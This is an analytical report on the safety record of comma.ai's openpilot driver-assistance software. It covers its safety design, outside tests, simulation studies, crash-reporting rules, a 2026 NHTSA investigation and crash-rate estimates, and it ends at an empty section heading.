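# The safety record of comma.ai's openpilot: outside tests, crash reports, modified versions and liability

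## What openpilot does and how it is meant to be safe

openpilot is open-source driver-assistance software that George Hotz's company comma.ai develops and gives away. It steers a car along its lane and, on many models, also accelerates and brakes to keep a distance from the vehicle in front. Owners add it to cars they already have, by fixing a camera unit to the windshield and plugging it into the car's wiring. comma.ai classes it as a Level 2 system. On the scale that engineers and regulators use for driving automation, which runs from 0 to 5, Level 2 means that the system controls steering and speed together while a human watches the road and remains the driver. In September 2026 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation after five crashes into stopped vehicles that killed three people, as Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA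 investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reported.

In late October 2026 comma.ai counted more than 30,000 cars on the road with one of its devices, about 415 million miles driven, and over 350 compatible models from 27 brands. The current device, the comma four, costs $999. The mileage total includes miles driven without openpilot engaged. In mid-2025, when the company was advertising a total of "100+ million" miles, it put the engaged share at 56 percent. If that share has held, openpilot itself drove around 230 million of the 415 million miles, and any crash rate depends on which of the two figures is used.

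comma.ai originally meant to sell a finished product, the comma one. In October 2016, before sales began, NHTSA sent Hotz a letter and an order demanding information about the device, with a warning that it could prohibit the sale of a defective system, and the next day Hotz cancelled it, complaining on Twitter of "regulators and lawyers" (Fortune's *This Self-Driving Car Startup Just Shelved Its Device* (2016) reproduces the exchange). He released the code for free instead and sold hardware without it, on the theory that "software is speech", a remark that appears in CleanTechnica's *Comma.ai Adds Driver Monitoring To Its Self-Driving Software Stack*. The licence notice in *openpilot Documentation* keeps to that line: it describes alpha-quality software for research purposes and adds, "This is not a product."

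### What the buyer installs

The computers in a modern car exchange short messages over a shared network called the CAN bus. One computer might broadcast wheel speed, while another, usually behind the windshield, sends the steering motor a request for a little torque to the left. Most cars built since 2016 can steer, accelerate and brake in response to such requests because the carmaker's lane keeping and adaptive cruise control depend on them, and openpilot uses the same requests.

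A buyer needs a supported car, the comma device, the software and a harness, which is a cable made for that particular car. According to the readme of *opendbc*, comma.ai's library for communicating with cars, the harness connects to two of the car's CAN buses and splits one of them so that the device can intercept the stock system's messages. The device then sends its own messages in their place, in the format the steering motor expects. At each start, the device reads the firmware versions of the car's components to identify the model. If it finds no match, it acts as a dashcam and leaves the stock system alone.

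On every supported car that it can steer, openpilot takes over lane centring from the stock system. On some models it also replaces the carmaker's adaptive cruise control, while on the rest the stock system still controls the accelerator and brake. Knowing from a crash report that openpilot was engaged is therefore not enough to tell whose software was responsible for slowing the car.

Even where it controls both steering and speed, openpilot does less than the phrase "self-driving" suggests. comma.ai warns in *Limitations* that its cruise control does not detect traffic lights or speed limits. The software also cannot check the blind spot before a lane change, so the driver has to look first and then nudge the wheel to begin. The same document requires the driver to "always keep control of the steering wheel", but comma.ai's marketing promises "hands free driving for the car you already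 have". The two statements can be reconciled if keeping control means having hands off the wheel but ready to take it, though a buyer might remember only the marketing promise.

### The safety model

comma.ai set out its approach in a blog post, *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, as three principles. The driver must always be paying attention. The driver must always be able to retake manual control immediately. And the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react safely. In its current *Safety* document comma.ai calls driver alertness "necessary, but not sufficient", and treats the other two principles as the engineering requirements.

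openpilot uses a camera in the device to film the driver and a neural network to judge whether they are looking at the road. According to CleanTechnica, the 2018 version showed a visual alert after the driver looked away for two seconds. After six seconds, in which a car at 70 mph covers about 190 metres, it slowed the car gently, eventually to a stop, and beeped until the driver took over. comma.ai has since revised the system many times. It now gives escalating warnings, and openpilot may become temporarily unavailable if the driver ignores them.

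The blog post describes a second check, a sensor for hands on the wheel, and says that either check alone would be acceptable "as long as Tesla does" the same. This standard relies on a competitor's practice and doesn't measure how well either check works. comma.ai later advertised the absence of "wheel nags", which leaves the camera to monitor the driver. In *Limitations*, the company concedes that the camera can fail in low light, in bright light, or when the driver's face is partly out of view, and that it cannot always tell when a driver is tired or inattentive.

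In a 2026 release, comma.ai retrained the driver monitor to recognise phone use. It compared the same 71 devices over the 60 days before the change and the 20 days after it, and found that phone use with openpilot engaged fell significantly. The result is encouraging but limited, because there was no control group and the devices were running development and test versions of the software, whose users are probably not typical. The camera also measures where the driver's face is pointing, and it is harder to tell from an image whether the driver has noticed a stopped truck ahead.

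The second principle, immediate takeover, depends on a separate microcontroller called the panda, which sits between the driving software and the car. The panda keeps a variable named "controls_allowed", which becomes true when the driver switches on cruise control and false when the driver cancels it or touches the brake pedal. While the variable is false, the panda blocks openpilot's control messages. This check does not depend on the neural network, so pressing the brake still blocks those messages if the driving software freezes or produces nonsense. When the panda powers up, its default mode sends nothing to the car.

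Pressing the accelerator originally also cancelled openpilot, but a later release let drivers accelerate with the system still engaged. While the accelerator is pressed, the panda blocks openpilot's own acceleration and braking commands. A driver who rests a foot on the accelerator therefore gets no braking from openpilot, even though it is still steering.

The driver can correct openpilot's steering by turning the wheel, but only because openpilot's torque is limited. A power-steering motor is strong enough to overpower a person. comma.ai's main protection is to use only the commands that the carmaker designed for driver assistance, which come with the carmaker's own torque limits. Some cars accept much stronger steering commands for parking themselves. When comma.ai's engineers tried these at speed in a Prius on a closed airstrip, the engineer who wrote up the test thought the car was going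 to flip.

On top of the carmaker's limits, the panda applies comma.ai's own actuation limits, which serve the third principle. *Safety* cites two international standards for them, ISO 11270 on lane keeping and ISO 15622 on adaptive cruise control. For steering, the company takes the standard to mean that at maximum actuation the car needs 0.9 seconds to move one metre sideways.

If the sideways acceleration were constant, moving one metre in 0.9 seconds would require about 2.5 m/s², a quarter of gravity. That is a firm swerve, but a person can counter it. A US highway lane is about 3.7 metres wide and an ordinary car about 1.8, so a car in the middle of its lane has slightly less than a metre on either side. In the worst case under the limit, the driver therefore has just under a second before the wheels reach the line. That is probably enough for someone with their hands on the wheel, but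 it is tight for someone with their hands in their lap.

comma.ai puts real work into checking this layer. It says that it observes the guidelines of ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of vehicle electronics, and that it tests each release in software, on hardware and in cars. The *opendbc* readme describes unit tests of the safety logic for every supported car variant, which must exercise every line of the safety code. The company also asks anyone who distributes a modified version to keep the monitoring and the limits intact. All of this is comma.ai's account of its own practice, and observing a standard's guidelines is a weaker thing than having an outside body certify the result. But the code is public, so others can inspect it, which is more than most carmakers offer.

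The tests check that the panda refuses forbidden commands, not that openpilot sees a parked fire engine. comma.ai is quite open about this. In its blog post, the company counts it as "the beauty of this safety model" that none of the functional safety depends on the neural network, and says that in a Level 2 system "doing nothing is always a safe option". That is right in the sense the company intends, because a system that lets go of the controls hands the car back to a driver who is supposed to be watching. But when a car is closing on a stationary vehicle at 70 mph, doing nothing causes the crash. The safety model guards against openpilot doing something wrong. If openpilot fails to act, only the driver and whatever emergency braking the carmaker fitted can prevent a crash.

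### What the braking cap costs

The limits on braking make this sharper. *Safety* gives no number for them, but control code that comma.ai has published for Toyota cars caps deceleration at 3.5 m/s², and I'll-brake-for-you systems of this kind generally stay well short of an emergency stop. A driver stamping on the pedal on a dry road can manage something like 8 m/s². The distance a car needs to stop from speed v at constant deceleration a is

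d = v² / 2a

At 70 mph (31.3 m/s), a car needs about 140 metres to stop at the capped rate and about 61 metres with hard braking. When the hard-braking car has stopped, the car braking at the capped rate is still doing about 52 mph. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so the difference is much smaller at town speeds and larger on fast roads. openpilot can run at up to about 92 mph, where stopping at the capped rate takes some 240 metres. These figures exclude the distance the car travels before the obstacle is noticed.

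Suppose the car in front changes lane and reveals a stationary vehicle 100 metres ahead. Even if openpilot detects the vehicle instantly and brakes as hard as its cap allows, the car still hits it at about 37 mph. A driver could stop in time, but only by braking hard within about 1.2 seconds. The first moments of capped braking feel the same whether or not the car will stop in time, and this worries drivers less than it should.

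 In plainer terms, a driver who feels the car begin to slow cannot tell from that alone whether it will stop.

The cap on braking makes false alarms less dangerous. comma.ai acknowledges in *Limitations* that openpilot may occasionally brake when there is no need to, and an unnecessary emergency stop on a highway could cause a rear-end collision. But because it can only brake gently, openpilot has to recognise a real obstacle much earlier than an attentive human would need to.

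Stopped vehicles are hard to recognize early. When comma.ai reworked its collision warning, it explained that a stopped car and a manhole cover look the same to a car's radar, so the software needs the camera to tell them apart. In *Limitations*, comma.ai says the cruise control may not work as intended when a vehicle in the same lane is not moving, or when the vehicle ahead moves away to reveal a stationary one. It also warns that openpilot may not steer around stopped vehicles.

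The company has tried to improve this. In the 2025 release *openpilot 0.10*, it cut the share of low-speed frames left out of the training data for detecting the car ahead from 78 to 52 percent. It then tested the new model in 25 simulated approaches to a stopped car, at various speeds, and reported significantly better detection, "especially when approaching at low speed". Better detection at low speed is useful in stop-and-go traffic, but there is less margin for stopping at high speed.

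The cap on openpilot's braking does not apply to the carmaker's automatic emergency braking, which is a separate function. comma.ai tells buyers that openpilot preserves this function, but there are exceptions. On some older Toyotas, for example, owners get openpilot's speed control by unplugging the carmaker's driving-support computer, which also disables emergency braking. openpilot has no emergency braking of its own, so the protection varies with the car. The *opendbc* readme lists adding it as a longer-term goal.

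## Outside tests: Consumer Reports and simulation studies

Most of what is known about openpilot's design comes from comma.ai, but outsiders have also tested the system. Consumer Reports' *Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2020), the best-known outside evaluation, gave the comma two, comma.ai's device at the time, 78 out of 100, ahead of Cadillac's Super Cruise with 69 and Tesla's Autopilot with 57. Consumer Reports is an American nonprofit that buys products anonymously and tests them, so the result carries some weight. Researchers who have run openpilot in simulators since 2018 have had less favourable results, finding that it quite often hits the car in front. Differences in what the tests measured help explain the contrast.

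### The 2020 test

Consumer Reports ran 36 tests on each system and rated each from 1 to 10, using both measurements and expert judgement. The testers first drove each car hundreds of miles to get used to it. They then tested it on a track in Connecticut, where they had repainted the lane lines to imitate awkward real roads, and drove it several times round a 30-mile public loop of neighbourhood streets and freeways. Twenty of the tests covered capability and performance, with thirteen on lane keeping and seven on adaptive cruise control. The other sixteen covered the controls and displays, and how the system interacted with the driver.

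The table compares the comma two with its two closest rivals. The scores out of ten, as reported by Brown (2020) in *Consumer Reports Tested Active Driving Assistance Systems. Who Won?*, come from a list of carmakers' systems that Consumer Reports had published a month earlier and that did not include the comma two. The other entries summarize the testers' comments.

| Category (number of tests) | comma two | Super Cruise | Autopilot |
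|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 78 | 69 | 57 |
| Capability and performance (20) | Among the best at lane keeping; harsh speed control | Good lane keeping | Best carmaker's lane keeping, 7/10 |
| Keeping the driver engaged (4) | Joint best driver monitor; stays on while the driver steers | Joint best driver monitor; goes into standby when the driver steers | No effective direct monitoring; steering hard to override |
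| Ease of use (7) | Informative display in an awkward place | Below Autopilot | Best carmaker's system, 7/10 |
| Clear when safe to use (3) | Tells the driver plenty about availability | Best carmaker's system, 8/10 | Works on roads with only a centre line |
| Unresponsive driver (2) | Warns when the driver's eyes leave the road | Best carmaker's system, 9/10 | First audible warning comes late |

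The comma two stayed in its lane well, and it came just behind Tesla on merges, splits and other lane-line obstacles. Its driver monitoring set it apart from Tesla. The testers judged its infrared camera and Cadillac's to be the best driver monitors in the group because both check that the driver's eyes are open and pointing forward. They also liked that a driver could steer around a pothole without switching the system off, and that the system was always clearly on or off, with a sound when it stopped steering. Most of the carmakers' systems went in and out of a standby mode with little more than a change of icon.

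They also complained that openpilot offered only one following distance, switched off when the driver pressed the accelerator (comma.ai later changed this), and accelerated and braked harshly while trying to hold a constant speed. They disliked the screen's position near the mirror, where drivers expect to see what is behind them.

The test car was a 2020 Toyota Corolla LE. Consumer Reports also tested Toyota's stock system in the same model, and it scored 40, which was 38 points below openpilot. Both systems used the same body, brakes and steering motor, so most of the gap presumably comes from comma.ai's device and software. Openpilot may also have done better in the Corolla than it would in some other cars, so its score is weak evidence of how it would perform in a Honda Accord, for example. Stumpf (2020), who had bought a comma device for his own Honda, wrote in *Consumer Reports Ranks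 This Aftermarket Driver Assistance Kit Above Tesla Autopilot* that performance varies drastically from car to car. He explained that Hondas can severely limit steering torque, while some Toyotas and Hyundais handle tight curves better.

Consumer Reports produced two rankings in 2020. The October ranking, published for the public, covered 17 carmakers' systems and put Super Cruise first. Gastelu (2020) gave its totals as 69 for Super Cruise, 57 for Autopilot and 52 for Ford's system. The November ranking, written for the car industry, had the same totals for these three but added the comma two as an eighteenth system and put it first. Consumer Reports did not intend this as advice to buy the device. It explained in the November document that it "does not endorse after-market modifications to all consumers" but thought carmakers could learn from the comparison.

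### What the score leaves out

None of the 36 tests checks whether a car stops when it approaches a stationary vehicle. Consumer Reports excluded active safety systems, such as automatic emergency braking, from the evaluation. The cruise-control tests assess how smoothly a car slows, how it reacts when another car cuts in, and whether it can follow traffic to a halt. One of them covers the car ahead moving out of the lane, which can suddenly reveal a stopped truck, but it rates only how promptly the system speeds up again.

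The score also doesn't measure how often cars running openpilot crash, which a few hundred miles driven by professional testers could not have shown. It applies only to comma.ai's own software as it stood in 2020, not to forks, whose developers may have changed the driver monitoring that earned the points.

Other organisations were testing for collisions. In the same year the American motoring association AAA drove systems from five carmakers for 4,000 miles. According to Fortune (2020), the cars hit a simulated broken-down vehicle about two-thirds of the time, at an average of 25 mph. AAA didn't test openpilot, so the result can't rank it, but it does show that weak responses to stopped cars were common among competing systems. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, now gives separate marks for assistance and safety. *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted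 Driving systems* explains that "Assistance Competence" covers areas such as driver monitoring and cruise control, while "Safety Backup" covers how well the car avoids hitting others. Separate marks let a buyer see when a system does well on one and badly on the other, which a single total would hide.

Consumer Reports left comma devices out of both rankings it published in 2023. Smith (2023) reported in *Ford BlueCruise, GM Super Cruise Rank Highest In Consumer Reports ADA Test* that the January ranking covered 12 carmakers' systems and put Ford's BlueCruise first with 84, Super Cruise second with 75 and Autopilot seventh with 61. Consumer Reports' update later that year, *Ford’s BlueCruise Remains CR’s Top-Rated Active Driving Assistance System*, covered 17 systems, with BlueCruise still first. BlueCruise's 84 and comma.ai's earlier 78 don't show which system is better, because by 2023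 Consumer Reports was using 40 tests instead of 36 and a 50-mile loop instead of a 30-mile one, and openpilot had gone through years of releases.

### Early simulations

A simulator lets researchers crash a car thousands of times, but it replaces the road and the other drivers with models. In *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018) used a simulator to test whether openpilot's control software could cope with false sensor data. They first worked out when a given command is dangerous. For instance, accelerating is dangerous when the car is closing on the one ahead and the gap is already below two or three seconds. Corrupting the radar, camera or car-sensor data at such moments exposed more hazards than corrupting it at random. In one run, false radar readings made openpilot brake too briefly and then accelerate into the car in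 front.

The study tested the 2018 control code and provides little evidence about how well openpilot's vision software works. comma.ai had not published that software, so the researchers substituted their own lane detector, and the simulator that comma.ai supplied modelled an endless straight lane.

Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, got comma.ai's actual neural networks running in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They put openpilot on a kilometre of highway with five other cars, varied the traffic and the weather, and stopped each run after ten seconds. Their difficulty was that failures were rare. To estimate a probability p to within a relative error ε by plain repetition takes roughly

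N = (1 − p) / (p ε²)

runs. If one run in 10,000 fails, an estimate good to 10 percent needs about a million of them. The researchers instead kept the most dangerous runs from each batch, varied them slightly and ran them again, moving step by step towards a crash. The probability of failure is then the product of the probabilities of each step, and each step is common enough to estimate cheaply.

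The researchers counted a failure whenever openpilot came within 0.1 seconds of a collision, so the total includes some very near misses. About one run in 10,000 failed. At the average speed of 20 m/s, a run covers 200 metres, so that is about one failure every 1,250 miles.

This rate is far too high for real roads. openpilot had by then driven more than 10 million miles, which would mean 8,000 crashes or near misses at that rate, and Norden and colleagues themselves noted the lack of publicly discussed incidents. Their simulated car had no radar, though most real ones did, and no driver to brake. The finding about how openpilot failed holds up better. With low sun in the camera, the vision software correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. The planning software used a best estimate that placed the car too far away, and openpilot accelerated into it. Neither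 part had malfunctioned, and testing them separately would have missed the problem.

### Cars that slow down or stand still

Weng, Zhu and Redmill (2022), in *A Formal Safety Characterization of Advanced Driver Assist Systems*, looked directly at following another car. They added simulated radar to the CARLA setup and searched for combinations of gap and speed from which openpilot would stay out of trouble. To accept a set of starting points as safe, they required an unbroken series of

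N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

safe runs, where ε is the risk they tolerate and 1 − β is their confidence. For openpilot they chose ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001, which comes to 66 runs in a row. That supports 99.9 percent confidence that a run has less than a one-in-ten chance of leaving the safe set. One in ten is a loose standard for a car, and the researchers met it only with the lead car moving at a steady speed.

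When the lead car was stationary, openpilot hit it in almost every run where its own speed reached 4.5 m/s (about 10 mph), with gaps of up to 30 metres. Even openpilot's gentle maximum braking stops a car from 10 mph in about three metres, so the braking cap cannot be the main explanation at that speed. Either openpilot did not recognise the stationary car, or the simulated picture and radar misled it. Weng and colleagues fairly point out that comma.ai does not offer openpilot for emergency collision avoidance, but stopping from 10 mph with twenty metres to spare is hardly an emergency.

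They also ran each of the 48 scenarios in Euro NCAP's emergency-braking test ten times. Openpilot sometimes stopped safely and sometimes crashed from identical starting conditions. One likely reason is that its components exchange messages without a fixed order. Norden and colleagues had to force an order to make their runs repeatable. A single track test of openpilot can therefore miss a failure, since a system that crashes in 30% of runs would still pass one trial 70% of the time.

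The software has changed a lot since then. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, tested version 0.9.7 in MetaDrive, the simulator that comma.ai uses. They first ran openpilot without interference, having it approach slower traffic at 50 mph in six situations, 20 times each. It crashed in 12 of the 120 runs. Ten of those crashes happened in the situation where the car ahead braked from 30 mph to a stop, when openpilot gave a collision warning but had too little room left to avoid a crash.

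The 20 runs started from two different distances, ten from each, so all ten crashes may have come from the same starting distance rather than occurring at random. Chen and colleagues attributed the failures to openpilot entering a curve too fast. They also saw it brake abruptly when approaching slower cars, even when there was no danger. Consumer Reports testers had made a similar complaint five years earlier.

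One objection to all these studies is that openpilot was trained on real video and may make mistakes simply because the test images are computer graphics. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) partly address this in *Lao Siji* by using a simulator that rebuilds photographic scenes from recordings of real drives. They ran a recent openpilot driving model, unaltered, through 433 scenes. It scored zero in 247 of them, mostly for leaving the road or the route, and 38 of the zeros were for at-fault front collisions.

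The figure of 247 is weak evidence about ordinary use. Many scenes required turns at junctions, which openpilot does not claim to handle, and the researchers could give it only a turn signal instead of a route. They also used their own speed-control software, and the surrounding cars replayed their recorded movements regardless of what openpilot did. The 38 front collisions, about 9 percent of the scenes, are more relevant to ordinary use, though the same caveats apply.

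Gao and colleagues then retrained the model to steer along a route and kept openpilot's estimate of where the vehicle ahead was. The retrained system had at-fault front collisions in 76 scenes, but only 15 when it used a speed rule based on that estimate. So openpilot's detection of the car ahead prevents many crashes, at least in these scenes. The number of remaining collisions barely changed however the researchers varied the training, and in several of them the car hit a standing vehicle while turning right.

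### When the camera is deceived

The 2025 study mainly tested which protections prevent accidents when something fools a car's camera. Earlier research had shown that a printed pattern in view of the camera can make a neural network misjudge the distance to the car ahead or the course of the lane. Chen and colleagues imitated this effect by altering the network's output by amounts taken from that research. Every deception worked by design, so the study doesn't measure how often one would succeed on a road. Without protection, all the deceived runs ended in an accident. The table gives the share of accidents that each protection prevented.

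| Protection | False distance | False lane course | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Emergency braking that relies on the deceived data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Driver, openpilot's command limits and independent emergency braking | 100% | 53% | 52% |

Emergency braking prevented every crash caused by false distance data when it had its own sensor, but fewer than one in five when it used the same false data as openpilot. This is a good reason to check whether a car keeps its carmaker's emergency braking after openpilot is installed.

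The last column shows that with both kinds of deception at once, the driver alone did better than the driver with every other protection added. Chen and colleagues had given emergency braking priority over the driver, and it cut in while the driver was trying to steer back into the lane. Faster reactions also prevented more accidents. Against a false lane course, a driver who reacted in one second prevented 78 percent of accidents, while one who took 3.5 seconds prevented 40 percent. These simulated drivers followed fixed rules and always noticed the danger and responded correctly, which real drivers do not always do.

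### How a high score and a weak response fit together

A scored road test is useful for comparing how systems behave in everyday driving. It uses a real car in real light, and testers can judge whether an alert is clear or a screen is badly placed. But it is likely to miss rare failures. Even a system that failed once in 1,250 miles, the pessimistic figure from the 2019 simulation, would get through 300 miles of testing without a failure about four times in five. Researchers can use simulations to search for rare failures and see how they unfold, but any estimate of how often they would happen on a road depends on the researchers' assumptions about traffic, weather and drivers.

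None of the 36 tests involved stopped cars, so the comma two's score of 78 does not reflect whether it stops for them.

The engagement scores measure whether the system notices when a driver looks away and whether it lets the driver join in the driving. Both matter because openpilot relies on the driver to make emergency stops. But the tests did not measure how quickly drivers brake after months of using the system. Pnina Gershon, a researcher at MIT, told Consumer Reports in 2023 that drivers often start to rely too much on such systems after a fairly short time. A driver can face the road, and so pass the camera's attention check, but still wait a moment to see whether the car will brake by itself.

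At 70 mph, a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react, as Chen and colleagues assumed, travels 78 metres before braking. If openpilot spots the obstacle instantly, that distance cancels the whole advantage of the driver's hard braking over openpilot's capped braking. A driver who reacts in one second needs 47 metres less to stop.

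## Crash reports and the 2026 federal investigation

Crash reports come from ordinary drivers on ordinary roads, some of them tired or asleep, so they can expose problems that testers and simulation researchers didn't think to look for. But some crashes are never reported, and it is often unclear from a report whether the driver, openpilot or the stock system was controlling the car.

### How a crash becomes known

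Most public data on American crashes with driver assistance comes through the Standing General Order, which NHTSA first issued in 2021. It requires the carmakers, developers and operators it names, but not car owners, to report certain crashes. Comma.ai has filed at least one such report. Under the version in force since June 2025, set out in NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a company must report a crash with a Level 2 system if the system was in use at any time within 30 seconds of the crash and at least one of these things happened: someone died, someone went to hospital for treatment, an airbag went off, or the car struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The company has five calendar days to report after receiving notice of the crash, according to a May 2026 NHTSA notice.

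These thresholds exclude many crashes. For example, nobody has to report a crash to NHTSA if a car running openpilot scrapes along a guardrail, no airbag deploys and the driver goes home with bruises.

The 30-second window has the opposite effect. It sensibly includes crashes in which the system switched off just before impact, but it also includes crashes in which the driver had been steering unaided for up to 30 seconds, or about 940 metres at 70 mph. Companies must also report information before they have verified it, and even if they disagree with it. A report is therefore weak evidence that driver assistance was on at the moment of impact, and weaker evidence that it caused the crash.

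The largest gap is that a company has to report only the crashes it hears about. NHTSA concedes that the maker of a privately owned Level 2 car may not learn of a crash unless the owner gets in touch. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, a 2026 submission, gives two examples involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks afterwards, from a social media post. It learned of another in Philadelphia after a month, when investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) called. Ford was already collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system, but it had not designed that collection to detect crashes. The NTSB, which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, concludes in *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* that nobody can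 be sure the Level 2 data are complete when carmakers have no means of learning about crashes.

Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to close this gap by making companies find and report crashes whenever they are technically able to receive data from their vehicles. Such a rule could matter a lot for comma.ai, because its devices upload some driving data to the company by default, though owners can turn this off. The carmaker may not know that an owner has fitted a comma device.

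Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation feature, whether the car was within the conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. A reader would look in the version and the written account for signs that the car was running a fork of openpilot. Consumer Reports argues that details of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever, be considered confidential".

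The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group in the United States, says the order is a growing burden and thinks NHTSA's forecast of 3,704 driver-assistance reports a year is too low. The number of reports cannot be used directly to rank systems, because the order does not require companies to disclose how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel.

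### What NHTSA is investigating

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation opened Preliminary Evaluation PE26007 on 21 September 2026. It covers openpilot and an estimated 30,000 comma three, comma 3X and comma four devices, but not the comma two that Consumer Reports tested in 2020. The agency lists five crashes into stopped or slow-moving vehicles in the car's own lane. Two crashes killed three people in total, and four injured 11 others, some seriously. According to Lambert, NHTSA learned of the crashes from reports under the Standing General Order, a consumer complaint and its own inquiries to police.

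NHTSA has confirmed little so far. It has established that the comma system was on or engaged in "multiple crashes". Carscoops' *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths* says all five crashes, which goes further than NHTSA's wording. A comma device can be mounted on the windshield but switched off, on but only recording, or running openpilot to drive the car. "On or engaged" covers both of the last two. Even when openpilot is driving, the car's stock system may be controlling the speed.

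NHTSA suspects that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to" the vehicles ahead. If openpilot did not recognise a stopped car, comma.ai would need to improve its vision software. If it recognised the car but braked too late or too gently, the fault would lie in the planning software or in the deliberate cap on braking. *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting, says the agency also suspects that some of the cars were running forks, including the car in at least one of the fatal crashes. *NHTSA Investigates Comma AI Openpilot After Fatal Crashes* (Castillo, 2026) reports that the agency wants to know which drivers had modified software.

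The opening document quotes comma.ai's marketing, including the slogan about hands-free driving, the promise that buyers can install the device themselves in 15 minutes, and the claim that openpilot "[c]an drive for hours without intervention". The last claim may well be true on a quiet highway, but hours without intervening also encourage drivers to rely on the system too much. NHTSA says it will examine openpilot's performance and the safeguards meant to keep the driving safe, so the investigation includes how comma.ai keeps drivers attentive.

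NHTSA gathers evidence during a Preliminary Evaluation. The agency can close the case or move it to a deeper engineering analysis, and the case can end in a recall.

### The five crashes

In February 2026, a 2022 Toyota RAV4 with a comma device hit a stopped emergency vehicle on a highway in Ascension Parish, Louisiana. IT之家 relays an earlier state police account of what appears to be the same crash. According to that account, the RAV4 struck an empty, marked Gonzales Police Department car that was standing in the left lane with its warning lights on while officers dealt with another crash. Two passengers in the back of the RAV4 died.

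comma.ai told NHTSA that the device "appears to have been running" third-party software, which press reports identify as the fork FrogPilot. If so, the device was on. That still does not establish that the software was steering or controlling the speed when the car hit. Flashing lights ought to make a stationary vehicle easier for a driver to notice from a distance, so there is also the question of what the driver was doing, which the published accounts leave open.

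In September 2025, a 2020 Honda Accord ran into a vehicle ahead on a Missouri highway at about 82 mph, causing serious injuries. The driver had reportedly set the cruise control to 80 mph and fallen asleep. These details come from *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), an article in the Chinese car-trade magazine 汽车商业评论, which attributes them to Honda. Honda cited a police report and papers from a lawsuit.

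This crash raises the hardest questions about driver monitoring, because the camera is meant to detect a sleeping driver. The magazine points out that investigators need to find out whether the monitoring was active, whether it detected that the driver had stopped paying attention, what warnings it gave, and what happened when the driver did not react. How openpilot can respond to an unresponsive driver depends on the car. Where it controls the speed, it can slow the car down. Where it only steers, it can sound a warning or stop steering, but it is unsafe to stop steering at 80 mph while the driver is asleep. A set cruise speed does not establish whether openpilot or Honda's own cruise control was controlling the car's speed, since both use one.

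In July 2026, a 2021 Toyota Corolla equipped with openpilot hit a stopped saloon car near Mona, Utah, at about 56 mph, according to 汽车商业评论. Consumer Reports had tested the comma two in nearly the same car, so openpilot was known to steer it well, although the software had changed greatly by the time of the crash.

If openpilot was controlling the speed, it would have needed about 90 metres to stop from 56 mph at its braking limit, while a driver braking hard would have needed about 40. A collision at 56 mph means the car either had barely slowed or had been going faster beforehand. The speed alone is not enough to tell whether the stopped car went undetected or the response came too late.

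Lambert looked up the five report numbers in NHTSA's public data and found four. One of the four was for a fatal crash, the one in Louisiana, so the missing report, number 30351-1807, is probably for the other fatal crash. That crash would have killed one person, since two of the three deaths were in Louisiana. NHTSA publishes the data monthly, so the report may be too recent to appear, but for now the crash's date, place and car are not public. By the same reasoning, the fourth report in the public data is probably for a crash in which nobody died.

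### Can the crashes be turned into a rate?

comma.ai's total of 415 million miles makes a calculation tempting. Two fatal crashes over that distance come to

2 / 4.15 = 0.48 per 100 million miles.

Two fatal crashes are too few to give a precise rate. If fatal crashes occur independently at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. A count of two is then compatible, at the 95 percent level, with a true average between 0.24 and 7.2 crashes over the same distance. Dividing by 4.15 gives roughly 0.06 to 1.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles.

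The United States had about 37,700 fatal crashes over roughly 3.25 trillion miles of driving in 2023, or about 1.16 per 100 million miles. The more familiar figure for that year, 1.26, counts deaths rather than fatal crashes. The national rate has fallen somewhat since. openpilot's rate of 0.48 is less than half the 2023 national rate, but 1.16 is well within its uncertainty range. If the rate stayed at 0.48, comma.ai's customers would need to drive about a billion miles before the upper end of the range fell below 1.16.

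The rate also depends on which mileage is used. If only the roughly 230 million miles that openpilot itself may have driven are counted, the rate is 0.87, with a range of about 0.1 to 3.1. At that mileage, one additional fatal crash that was never reported to NHTSA would put openpilot above the national average, compared with three at the larger mileage.

The comparison would have other problems even with more miles. People tend to use driver assistance on highways, which have fewer fatal crashes per mile than other roads. openpilot also needs a fairly modern car with electronic steering, and modern cars protect their occupants better than the older ones that make up much of the national fleet. Both differences would make openpilot look good even if it added nothing to safety. It is unclear how much of the mileage comes from forks, or whether the company's total includes all fork mileage.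 Part of the total also predates the comma three, and some was driven before 2021, when there was no Standing General Order to bring a fatal crash to light.

NHTSA's list contains only collisions with slow or stopped vehicles, whereas the national figure also includes cars that leave the road, head-on collisions and pedestrian deaths. Rear-end collisions account for fewer than one in ten fatal crashes nationally. At that share, an average fleet would be expected to have fewer than 0.5 fatal rear-end crashes in 415 million miles, and cars running openpilot have had two. This comparison isn't fair either, because NHTSA opened the case after noticing these particular crashes, and anyone who chooses the category after seeing the cases is likely to find an excess. Highway driving also produces a different mix of crashes from driving in general.

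The numerator could also shrink. The count of fatal crashes for comma.ai's own software would fall to one or none if investigators find that the driver had switched openpilot off before a crash, or that a fork's changes were responsible. I would not read the figures as evidence that openpilot is safer or more dangerous than an unaided driver.

### The same kind of crash with BlueCruise

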